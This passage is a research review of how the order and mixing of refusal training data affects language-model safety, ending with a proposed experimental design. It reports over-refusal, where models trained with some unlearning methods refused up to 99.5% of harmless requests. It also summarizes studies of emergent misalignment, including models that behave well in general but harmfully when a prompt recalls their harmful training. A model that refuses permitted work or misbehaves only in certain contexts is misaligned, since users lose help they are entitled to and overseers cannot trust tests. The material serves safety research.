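A small amount of safety data protects a model better if the examples are well chosen. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added up to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They first compared four kinds of example, adding 50 at a time. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, or helpful answers to harmless requests.

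They then tested whether spreading the examples evenly over harm categories helped. The table gives harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 4. The score with no safety data was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Even over harm categories | Even, refusals of harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
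| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, a set of refusals spread evenly across categories did better than a random sample by more than the reported uncertainty. With 500 or more, the difference was too small to be sure of, probably because a random sample of that size already covers most categories. The test prompts came from the same list of categories that guided the sampling, so the results are about coverage of known harm types, not transfer to new ones.

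In this experiment, a set of 150 safety examples averages about one per batch of 128, and more than a third of randomly filled batches would contain none. Mixing therefore seems to help even when the model goes several steps without training on a refusal.

Safety data can also be introduced earlier, during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced refusals and rewritten harmful texts at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. All the models then received the same instruction and safety training, followed by an epoch of harmless mathematics. After the mathematics training, the models that had received safety data from the 20% mark gave the fewest harmful answers under ordinary sampling.

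Models that started on safety data earlier in pretraining were also trained on more of it in total, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. That could explain why starting at 20% gave more durable safety than starting at 60%, but not why it gave more than starting at 0%, since the models that started at 0% had the most safety data. Some general learning before the safety data may therefore help. Refusal fine-tuning introduces every harm type after pretraining, so this result does not favor any order among them.

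### Mixing harmless data into harmful training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and disagree about whether interleaving harmless data prevents it. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (ICML 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how misalignment is tested. The standard benchmark uses short prompts, and lengthening them substantially changed the misalignment measured in 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

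No single property of the interleaved data explained the conflicting results. But the researchers found a region of the model's activations that predicted whether a set of harmless examples would work, and rewriting examples to fall within it greatly reduced misalignment. The choice of data also mattered in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), where the best overall results came from choosing interleaved examples by perplexity gap, the difference in how well two models predict the same text.

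*ContextLift* (2026) shows how a test can miss misalignment. Mixing in 20% general safety data lowered the misalignment rate to between 1.9% and 5.6%. When the test prompt included one sentence recalling the subject of the harmful training, the rate rose to 18.9% for computer security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Putting a sentence about the situation before the requests in the safety data helped, but repeating the same safety examples did not.

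The model had apparently learned to behave well in general and badly in one context, much as Chen's model used a marker in the prompt to keep two mathematical conventions apart. The closest parallel in refusal training is mixing harmful and harmless requests, which could teach a model to decide whether to refuse based on superficial cues, such as the length or setting of the prompt.

### When the next block also teaches refusal

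Whether training on a later block causes forgetting of an earlier one depends on how their content relates. Chen and colleagues found forgetting between different mathematics skills, but no sign of it when they split one collection of problems into random halves that followed the same convention. Interleaving the halves scored 1.0 point lower than blocking them, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 0.7 higher. Harm types fall somewhere between these cases because the subject changes but the response stays much the same.

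*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) comes closer by training models on two kinds of refusal in sequence: declining harmful requests and declining questions the model cannot answer. Models that learned the safety refusals first still refused harmful requests at a high rate after the second stage, but their general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially. The researchers suggest that training on safety refusals and then on knowledge refusals can suppress answers of all sorts. The later training seems to have added to the earlier refusals so much that the models became less useful.

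The only published experiment found for this report that adds harm categories in sequence points to the same danger. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, described earlier, trained a Llama 2 chat model on three harm categories in turn. It used unlearning, which makes harmful answers less likely instead of teaching refusals. The original model gave harmful answers to 24.8% of test requests and refused 8% of harmless ones. Simple unlearning reduced harmful answers to 3.1% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 27.1%, averaged over the three stages. Another unlearning method eliminated harmful answers but made the model refuse 99.5% of harmless requests. With the paper's own method, the model gave harmful answers to 8.4% of test requests and refused 4.3% of harmless ones.

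Averages over the stages cannot show whether the model became less safe on the first category while it trained on the later ones. The two simpler methods also made the model much worse at general conversation, so their low harmful response rates are less meaningful. Even so, over-refusal was clearly a problem for both methods, and any forgetting was too mild to keep the average harmful response rate high.

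There is also reason to expect a second block of refusals to cause fairly small changes. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safe models on harmless examples chosen by the size of their gradients. Training on the examples with the largest gradients raised a Qwen model's harmful response rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on those with middling gradients raised it only to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, where the model would have given longer ones. After a block of fraud refusals, a flat refusal of a malware request is already a likely answer, so its gradient should be fairly small. A self-harm block that trains the model to give supportive answers could cause larger changes.

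The drop in refusals after training on code or science questions is therefore probably larger than the drop in fraud refusals that a malware block would cause. It is a better estimate for a run that ends with a long block of harmless examples, because that would resemble ordinary fine-tuning with no safety data.

Training on one harm type could still plausibly weaken refusals of another. For example, the features specific to fraud refusals could fade during a malware block, and a high learning rate late in the run would make this worse. Refusals of poaching requests should weaken less, because every block trains the shared part of refusal.

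Developers adding a harm type to a finished model cannot interleave it from the start, but they can use replay instead. The six-order experiment suggests that about one old example for every ten new ones could be enough. The old examples should cover many harm types and include plenty of harmless requests, since over-refusal was the main drawback of replay in that experiment.

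## Where the comparison with human learners fails

Much of the case for both mixing and grouping harm types comes from experiments on people. But when researchers gave people and neural networks the same two tasks, people did best when they practiced each task in a long block, while networks trained that way lost the first task as they learned the second. People can hold recent examples in mind, compare them and look for a rule. In ordinary fine-tuning, little carries over from one batch to the next except small changes to the network's parameters.

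### The same two tasks for people and networks

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), about 200 adults saw one tree at a time and decided whether to plant it in a virtual garden. There were two gardens. In one, a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Participants had to work out these rules from the points they won or lost.

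Each participant had 200 training trials in each garden. One group finished all 200 trials in one garden before moving to the other. A second group switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every two trials, and a fourth had the gardens in random order. The test used new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

The group that trained on each garden in one long block did best, beating the random-order group by *d* = 0.47 and the group that switched every two trials by *d* = 0.80. It also outperformed the random-order group on test trials where the garden had just changed (*d* = 0.43), although its members had changed gardens only once in training. People in this group mostly used a separate rule for each garden. People trained in random order were more likely to use a single compromise rule for both, such as planting any tree with enough leaves and branches combined.

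The benefit depended on the type of rule, because all four groups were about equally accurate when each garden's rule combined leafiness and branchiness, which made it hard to put into words. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored 55% or less on the test, which removed about a quarter of the 768 people they recruited for all their experiments. This could distort the comparison if one training order led more people to score that low.

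Flesch and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on the same gardens, with 10,000 trials per garden and 20 runs of each order. With random order, the networks soon reached near-perfect accuracy in both gardens. Networks trained in blocked order mastered the first garden, but their accuracy on it fell to chance after training on the second.

However, the two gardens often require opposite answers for the same tree. A leafy tree with few branches might belong in one garden but not in the other, so training on the second garden can undo what the network learned in the first. Fraud and malware requests, by contrast, both call for refusal. The networks' collapse is therefore more relevant to the risk of separating harmful requests from harmless ones in training than to the risk of separating one harm type from another.

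### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, explain why blocking can help people and hurt networks. They distinguish two ways a network can learn. In-context learning uses examples in the current input and leaves the parameters unchanged, as when someone shows a chatbot three translations and asks for a fourth. In-weight learning changes the parameters, as fine-tuning does. They propose that in-context learning, which they compare to human working memory, can benefit from blocking. In-weight learning benefits from interleaving because later training can overwrite earlier training.

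They tested this with a task in which items varied along two features, such as the length and angle of a line. One feature decided an item's category in the simple version, while both mattered in the "rotated" version. People had done better with blocking on the simple version (*d* = 0.47) and with interleaving on the rotated one (*d* = 0.33).

A small transformer that learned only by changing its weights did better with interleaving on both versions. During blocked training, its accuracy on the first category fell sharply while it trained on the second.

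Russin and colleagues then trained another transformer on 12,000 different tasks of the simple kind, until it could learn a new one from examples in its input. With its weights frozen, it did better when the examples came in blocks. When the researchers let the weights change, the network reproduced both human results. On the simple version, it solved the blocked task from its input and made few errors, so its weights changed little. On the rotated version, it made many errors, which caused large weight changes and, with blocked training, forgetting.

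The blocking advantage in this network was partly built in, because all 12,000 practice tasks presented their examples in blocks. The researchers confirmed that the choice of practice tasks determined whether the advantage appeared.

Their tests of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 avoid this problem because neither model had been trained on such tasks. Each prompt gave the positions of nine colored animals on a five-by-five grid, and the model had to predict the positions of the other 16. Color determined one coordinate and species the other. In an earlier study of the same task, 47 of 58 people worked out the unseen positions after learning the examples in blocks, compared with 36 of 60 who learned them interleaved. Both models also did better with blocked examples. Russin and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary writing may have led the models to treat consecutive examples as related. They did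 not fine-tune either model, so these results concern only the order of examples within a prompt.

Small networks that learned this task only through weight updates remembered the nine study examples better when the examples were mixed than when they were grouped, but failed on the 16 new combinations with either order. The networks started from random weights, so a pretrained model might do better.

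Refusal training is mainly in-weight learning. The program usually presents each request and its safe answer as a separate input, so the model can't attend to an earlier fraud request when it processes a malware request. The fraud request can affect the response only through its earlier effect on the weights. An exception occurs when an engineer packs several short examples into one input and lets the model attend from each to the earlier ones. The model could then predict a refusal partly because the previous answers were refusals, which would lower the loss and leave less for the model to learn in its weights.

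The people who did well after blocked study often seem to have worked out a rule during the session. Fine-tuning on separate examples gives a model no opportunity to do this, which weakens the human evidence for grouping more than the evidence for mixing.

But blocked practice can cause forgetting even when the weights are frozen, at least when similar requests need different responses. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions or saving notes. In one experiment, the agents first did 50 tasks in which they had to ask the user for missing information, then 50 in which the user had supplied everything and unnecessary questions counted against them. An agent that rewrote a shared set of instructions improved by 15.5 points on the first kind of task, but had lost 13 of those points by the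 end of the second block. An agent that saved separate notes gained 12.5 points and lost 8 of them.

### One response for every harm type

People in the painting experiments had to tell painters apart, whereas a model can give fraud and malware requests the same refusal.

A closer human experiment would have people study forgeries of several painters, either one painter at a time or mixed, and then tell forgeries from genuine paintings for a painter they had not studied. The useful comparison would be between a forged Seurat and a real one. The equivalent in refusal training is alternating harmful requests with harmless look-alikes.

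This comparison could help with new harm types. Suppose a model scores each request by adding one weight if the topic is fraud and another if the intent is harmful. A score of 1 means refuse and 0 means answer. "Write an email that tricks customers into sending me their bank passwords" has both features, and its target score is 1. "List the signs of an email that tries to steal bank passwords" has only the topic, and its target is 0. A poaching request, which is not in the training data, has only the harmful intent.

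Both weights start at zero. The table gives the final scores, assuming that in the two blocked orders the model fits each example completely before moving on.

| Training | Fraud request | Fraud-prevention request | Poaching request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud request only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fraud, then prevention | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prevention, then fraud | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternating until both fit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

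Training on the fraud request alone raises both weights to 0.5, because either feature can explain the refusal. Training on the prevention request next lowers the topic weight to zero but leaves the intent weight at 0.5. When the two requests alternate, the fraud request raises both weights again each time, and the prevention request then removes the increase in the topic weight. Only the intent weight keeps growing, so the model eventually refuses the poaching request too.

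In the earlier example where fraud and malware each had their own topic feature, training on both together gave a held-out request a score of 0.67. So in these simple models, adding one harmless look-alike helps more than adding a second harm type.

The result depends on the two requests differing only in intent, but they also differ in form. One asks for an email and the other for a list, so a real model might learn to refuse requests for emails. Look-alikes with varied wording would make that less likely. It is also unclear how much the order of harmful and harmless examples matters in practice, since Zbib and colleagues' comparison was inconclusive.

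### Comparing examples and spacing them out

Even when examples are worth comparing, a network does not compare them as a person does. The training program averages the gradients in each batch. In the fraud example, the contrast between the two requests affects training only because one raises the topic weight and the other lowers it.

This is also true of smaller batches. Flesch and colleagues trained their networks on one tree at a time, and the only trace of the previous tree was a slight change in the weights. If people benefit from interleaving mainly by noticing differences between neighboring examples, a network lacks that process.

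Spacing also works differently. People forget between study sessions, but a network's parameters stay the same between training steps, so an engineer could pause training for a month without affecting the result. The effect of spacing depends instead on the training that takes place between one fraud example and the next.

The timing of the test also affects people's results. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* describes a study by Rohrer and colleagues in which people scored higher after interleaved practice both one day and 30 days later, and the advantage may have grown over time. A model whose training has ended would perform the same on both days, apart from randomness in its answers.

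In people, the effort of recalling something is supposed to make the memory last longer than if they had never begun to forget it. Fine-tuning has a rough counterpart to this effort. If training on malware has weakened a model's fraud refusals, the next fraud example will have a higher loss and usually a larger gradient, but the larger update may only repair the damage. Fine-tuning also supplies the correct answer for every example, so the model never has to produce a refusal unaided.

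People may also mix topics that they study in separate blocks. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* discusses complementary learning systems theory, which holds that the brain replays memories of earlier experiences among new ones. Someone who studies fraud on Monday and malware on Tuesday may therefore replay Monday's material along with Tuesday's without trying to. A network replays earlier examples only if an engineer adds replay to its training.

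### New examples and prior knowledge

Most human experiments test new examples of categories that people have already studied, so they are weak evidence about held-out harm types. Flesch and colleagues showed participants new trees but kept the same two gardens. The colored-animal task went a little further and tested new combinations, such as a blue alligator after participants had seen a blue elephant and a red alligator. The main exception is Schorn and Knowlton's test of unfamiliar key sequences, where the results favored interleaving.

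A language model also starts with far more relevant knowledge than the participants in most of these studies. Someone learning to recognize unfamiliar painters has to discover each style from a few pictures, whereas a pretrained model may already recognize many kinds of harm. Refusal training is more like telling an experienced moderator about a new policy than teaching a beginner what fraud is. Even harm types held out of refusal training are usually not new to the model.

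Prior knowledge can change the effect of training order. In a second experiment, Flesch and colleagues asked people to arrange the trees by similarity before training. Those who tended to arrange them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked practice, as long as the garden rules used those two features separately.

The researchers found a related effect in networks when they first trained one to reconstruct pictures of trees through a narrow bottleneck, so that it learned to describe each tree by its leafiness and branchiness. A new network that reused part of it for the gardening task forgot less under blocked training, though it still forgot some. How much the untrained networks forgot is therefore a poor guide to how much a pretrained language model would forget during a malware block. Grouping and mixing may also both teach a pretrained model less, because it does not have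 to discover the harm types from the refusal data.

### Which parts of the comparison survive

Some researchers still see a useful parallel. *The Memory Paradox* (2025) argues that interleaving helps both brains and artificial networks retain skills. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) cites "desirable difficulties", the idea that harder practice produces longer-lasting learning, as a reason to use interleaved training on pretrained vision models.

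The parallel is most convincing for forgetting. Both people and neural networks can lose earlier knowledge if they store it in overlapping patterns, where a change for one item also affects others. *Interleaving facilitates the rapid formation of distributed representations* treats a need for interleaving as a sign of this kind of storage and looks for evidence of it in people. Russin and colleagues also suggest that such forgetting may explain part of the human interleaving effect. But basing the comparison on forgetting makes the human experiments less necessary to the case for mixing harm types, because studies of networks already show forgetting directly.

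A better reply to the objections is that people and networks can make the same mistake even if they learn differently. Any learner that sees only part of a problem can settle on a rule that works for that part and fails elsewhere. Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*, tested this with a task where different-looking items shared a response.

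Participants watched a cloud of moving dots. They pressed one key if the dots were mostly yellow and moving up or mostly blue and moving down, and a second key for the other two combinations. In the blocked order, participants might see mostly yellow dots early in training and mostly blue dots later. During the yellow trials, they could do well by attending to direction alone.

The researchers gave each order to 50 people and simulated 10,000 small networks on an equivalent task. The table gives the share of learners who were more than 65% accurate.

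| Learners | Order | End of training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Random | 46% | 40% |
| People | Blocked by feature | 63% | 16% |
| Networks | Random | 19% | 1% |
| Networks | Blocked by feature | Nearly 100% | 0% |

All the test trials were difficult, which probably lowered test scores after both training orders. Even so, people and networks that practiced in blocks did well in training but then did worse on the full task than those trained in random order. The randomly trained networks eventually learned the task with much more practice, while those trained in blocks were still no better than chance after an additional 1,000 times their original amount of training.

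This experiment is closer to refusal training than the painting studies are, because different-looking items share a response. It also supports the warning that good performance during blocked training can be misleading. The problem seems to have been that both people and networks learned a narrow rule, as the case for mixing predicts.

But the rule in this task reverses between blocks. Upward movement calls for one key when the dots are yellow and the other when they are blue. A fraud block might teach a model to refuse requests that mention bank details, but a malware block would not then teach it to answer them. The parallel is stronger if the training data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The word "kill" might be a good sign of harm in a block on violence but a poor one in a block on computing, where people ask how to kill a process.

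The networks also had only four hidden units, and the test used the same four combinations of color and direction as the training. Strittmatter and colleagues note that in related work, ordering examples from easy to hard helped small networks but did not significantly improve a deep one. Neither result shows how a large language model would respond to training on one harm type at a time.

In another study, *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, people learned a spatial task and a conceptual task. When the two shared a structure, mixing them hurt performance, while blocking them improved it and helped people transfer what they had learned. This happened only when people learned the conceptual task first, and a neural network model reproduced the results. If harm types also share a structure, mixing them might not always be better, and the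 order of the blocks could matter as much as the decision to use them.

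## How a direct experiment could be run

An experiment on a small open model could directly test the effect of category order. The experimenters would train copies of the model on the same refusal examples in different orders, then test them on harmful requests from categories absent from training. Changing only the order is hard. For instance, sorting examples by category can also change how much each category counts in the loss, and that alone could produce a difference.

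### Model and data

The starting model should have no safety training. Ordinary released models have already been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the order of further training can have little effect. Kumar and colleagues used models whose refusals had been removed, but those models had once learned to refuse many kinds of harm, and training on one kind might bring back refusals of the others. A helpful-only model like the one Del Pinal and colleagues started from is a better choice.

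Eight suitable categories are fraud, disinformation, malware, privacy violation, weapons, illegal drugs, harassment and animal cruelty. In each of four rounds, the experimenters train on six and hold out two: fraud and malware, then disinformation and privacy violation, then weapons and harassment, then drugs and animal cruelty. These pairs keep related categories apart, so when fraud is held out, for example, disinformation stays in the training data. The experimenters can then check whether the model handles fraud worse when disinformation came early in the run.

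Two judges label each request with every category that applies, much as Del Pinal and colleagues screened their narrow data sets. The experimenters then drop any request with more than one label. The remaining requests fit the categories more neatly than real requests do, so the dropped ones could serve as an extra test.

As an illustration, suppose each category has 240 harmful and 240 harmless requests, and each batch has 12 of each. A category then fills 20 batches, and one epoch over six categories takes 120 steps. If every model ends up refusing almost everything, the comparison will be uninformative, so a pilot should find an amount of data that leaves a harmful response rate of around 10% on the held-out categories.

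### The orders to compare

| Order | Categories in each batch | Steps before the category changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full blocking | One | 20 |
| Short blocks | One | 5 |
| Alternation | One | 1 |
| Mixed batches | All six | – |

A mixed batch has two harmful and two harmless requests from each category. To test the difficulty view, two more orders arrange mixed batches from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

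Full blocking needs to be tested with several category orders, because the order may matter as much as the blocking. For example, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a loss of general ability that did not occur when the models learned the knowledge refusals before the safety refusals.

Six sequences can put every category in each position once and directly after each other category once. With the categories numbered 1 to 6, the first sequence is 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. Each later sequence adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 6 becoming 1. Short blocks and alternation can use the same six sequences, and the orders with mixed batches can use six random arrangements.

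With four held-out pairs, each order needs 24 runs, so six orders and two learning-rate schedules need 288. Kumar and colleagues used about 450 to 600 GPU-hours for 45 runs, including the tests, so 288 similar runs would take roughly 2,900 to 3,800. The actual GPU time should be much lower, because each of their runs processed about 37,000 preference pairs, counting repeats, while each run in this experiment would process 2,880 single answers.

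The experimenters also have to make sure that the model sees the examples in the intended order. They should switch off automatic shuffling, which undermined the comparison by Zbib and colleagues, and record which examples the program uses at each step. Grouping examples by length can also reorder them. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, the researchers switched off this grouping in some control runs and allowed about 10% more updates. Together, these changes shifted the average harmful response rate by up to 3.3 points, which is as large as many plausible effects of category order.

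### Keeping everything else equal

Every batch needs the same share of harmless requests. If the fraud block had fewer than the malware block, the two would differ in more than their harm type, and harmless requests can greatly change how often a model refuses. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding an equal number of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal of similar harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version of the training and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

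Each category should include some harmless requests that resemble its harmful ones. For fraud, these could include questions about how to report a scam. When the experimenters hold fraud out of training, they should hold out these questions too. Otherwise the model would be trained to answer questions about fraud but not to refuse fraud requests, which could make transfer look worse than it is.

The experimenters should also balance the blocks for difficulty. In the same study, harmless examples reduced over-refusal of jailbreak-like prompts by 35 to 49 points when the harmful examples were selected at random, but by only 22 to 35 points when they were the hardest ones. Using Kumar and colleagues' difficulty score, the experimenters score all the harmful requests with the starting model, sort them into thirds, and choose 80 from each third in every category. Each batch then gets four requests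 from each third, except in the two orders that vary difficulty. Because the score may partly reflect subject matter, they should check the balance with a second measure, such as the starting model's loss on the safe answer.

The loss can also give categories unequal weight. Many training programs average the loss over all answer tokens in a batch, so long answers count for more. Suppose malware refusals have 20 tokens each and refusals in the other five categories have 100. In a mixed batch, malware would supply a sixth of the refusals but only 20 of every 520 refusal tokens, or about 4%. In a malware block, it would supply all the refusal tokens. Mixing would then reduce the weight of the malware examples as well as changing their order.

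To prevent this, the program should average the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. This also stops long helpful answers from outweighing short refusals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* used a partial version of this, averaging the loss separately for safety examples and task examples. Giving refusals in every category a similar length and style also helps.

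The learning-rate schedule particularly affects blocked runs. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the 120 steps, the first block gets 11/36 of the run's total learning rate, or 31%, and the last gets 1/36, or 3%. With a constant rate, each block gets a sixth. Running both schedules shows whether the effect of a category's position comes from the order itself or from the size of the training steps. The constant rate should be half the falling schedule's starting rate, so that the totals match, and neither schedule should restart between blocks.

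### What to measure

The main outcome is the rate of harmful responses to requests from the two held-out categories. The experimenters should also test new requests from the six trained categories and average the results by position in the sequence. Every category appears once in every position, so differences in difficulty between categories cancel out when the positions are compared.

Testing after every 20 steps would help explain any difference between blocked and mixed training. If a blocked model improves on the held-out categories and later gets worse, it has probably forgotten something. If it improves only slowly with each new category, the early blocks may have taught it narrow rules. The experimenters could also train a copy of each finished model on one more mixed batch of old examples. If that closes most of the gap, the damage was easy to reverse.

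A model can do well on held-out harms by refusing more of everything, so the experiment should test over-refusal separately. Zbib and colleagues suggest a useful rule for such trade-offs, counting one result as better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one.

The experiment may need more than one test of over-refusal. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, the Llama model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 4.8% to 10.4% on one benchmark after training with replay, but barely changed on another, going from 72.4% to 72.3%. A researcher using only the second benchmark would have missed the increase.

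Automatic judges can also miss harmful answers. Of 100 answers that Kumar and colleagues' judge had labelled safe, 13 were harmful. If a judge with that error rate labelled 10% of answers harmful, the true figure would be about 22%. The error rate may be lower for well-trained models, because the sample included answers from models with no safety training. Still, human annotators should check a sample of the answers labelled safe from each training order, without knowing which order produced them.

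Fine-tuning can also damage a model enough to make its answers incoherent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes incoherent answers for which safety judgments were unreliable. The experimenters should count such answers separately, since a model that responds incoherently to a request about explosives hasn't learned to refuse it. They should also match prompt lengths across categories, because *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that controlling length in the training data raised refusal of political requests, especially short ones.

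### How many runs and test requests

Sweeney gives a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a real difference through the noise from random shuffling:

$$n \ge \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

$n$ is the number of runs of each order, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the two orders. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the standard deviation is 2 points and the true difference is 3 points, $n$ is 15.7 × 4/9 = 6.98, so each order needs seven runs.

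The table gives the number of runs per order for several illustrative values.

| Noise between runs | 3-point difference | 2-point difference | 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 points | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 44 | 99 | 393 |

Noise of 2 points is plausible but far from certain. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, the standard deviation of the harmful response rate over three seeds was 0.5 to 2.5 points, depending on the model and method. Kumar and colleagues' Qwen runs with standard DPO varied by five to ten points. A pilot should therefore measure the noise separately for each order, since blocked runs may vary more than mixed ones. The smallest numbers in the table are also a little too low, because the formula treats the noise as known.

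With noise of 2 points, 24 runs per order could detect a difference of about 1.6 points. A single held-out pair has only six runs per order, enough to detect a difference of about 3.2 points. The experimenters should choose one main comparison in advance, such as full blocking against mixed batches with a decaying learning rate. Comparing all four category orders with one another would take six comparisons, and a standard correction for these would raise the number of runs needed to detect a 3-point difference from seven to 11 per order.

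The number of test requests limits precision too. If a model answers 10% of 240 requests harmfully, the sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{240}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. It would take about 1,000 requests to halve it. Very small tests can be misleading. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the drop in safety when general data reached 40% of the mixture, from 100% to 93.8%, came from a single answer out of 16.

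Giving every model the same requests makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a blocked model and a mixed model answer the same 240 requests. Twelve requests get a harmful answer only from the blocked model, and five only from the mixed model. The blocked model's rate of harmful answers is then 2.9 percentage points higher, with a sampling error of about 1.7 points. If each model answered a separate set of 240 requests and gave harmful answers to about 10% of them, the error would be closer to 3 points.

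The experiment would still cover only eight harm categories, even with more runs and more requests. If the true effect of order varied between categories with a standard deviation of 3 points (again an illustrative figure), the average over eight categories would have a standard error of about one point as an estimate of the effect for harm types in general.

### What each view predicts

| View | Held-out categories | Trained categories | Evidence against it |
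|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing helps | Fewest harmful answers with mixed batches, most with full blocking | Early blocks do worse than late ones | Full blocking does as well as mixed batches on held-out categories |
| Grouping helps | Fewer harmful answers with blocks than with mixed batches | Blocks also help with new wording | Mixed batches do as well or better with both schedules |
| Category order matters little | All four category orders give similar rates, especially with a decaying learning rate | Position makes little difference | A clear gap between category orders with a decaying rate |
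| Difficulty matters instead | The four category orders are alike, but easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy differ | Difficulty matters more than position | Both difficulty orders do the same as ordinary mixed batches |

Comparing alternation with the other orders would help distinguish between two possible reasons grouping might help. Each batch in alternation contains a single category, as in the blocked orders, so alternation should beat mixed batches if the benefit comes from more consistent gradients within a batch. If the model instead needs a long run of similar examples to find what they share, only the blocked orders should help.

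A small or noisy experiment would often find no difference even if one existed, so finding none is not enough to support the third view. The experimenters should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 2 points. With 24 runs per order and noise of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.1 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would then rule out a difference of 2 points for these eight categories.

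### What small models could not show

The experiment would use supervised fine-tuning on a model of perhaps 8 billion parameters, probably with adapters to save memory. The main comparison is worth repeating without adapters, because fine-tuning all the parameters gives later training blocks more room to overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Running the experiment at several model sizes could reveal a trend, but extrapolating it to a model many times larger would be a guess.

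Large developers also train safety in other ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes reinforcement learning on a deliberate mixture of single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks where the model uses tools, across every harm category in the company's policy. Safety tasks have a fixed weight of 5% in the overall training mixture. In a batch of 240 tasks, about 12 would concern safety, so even a block focused on fraud would consist mostly of unrelated tasks. An effect found in batches containing only safety data and harmless requests might disappear in this broader mixture.

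Reinforcement learning also makes it impossible to hold the training examples constant. The model learns from its own answers, so two copies that get the same requests in different orders soon train on different text. A model that starts with fraud may already write safer answers when it reaches malware, so there would be fewer harmful answers for the reward to discourage. Experimenters could keep the requests and rewards the same, but any difference in the results would reflect both the order and the answers each model happened to produce.
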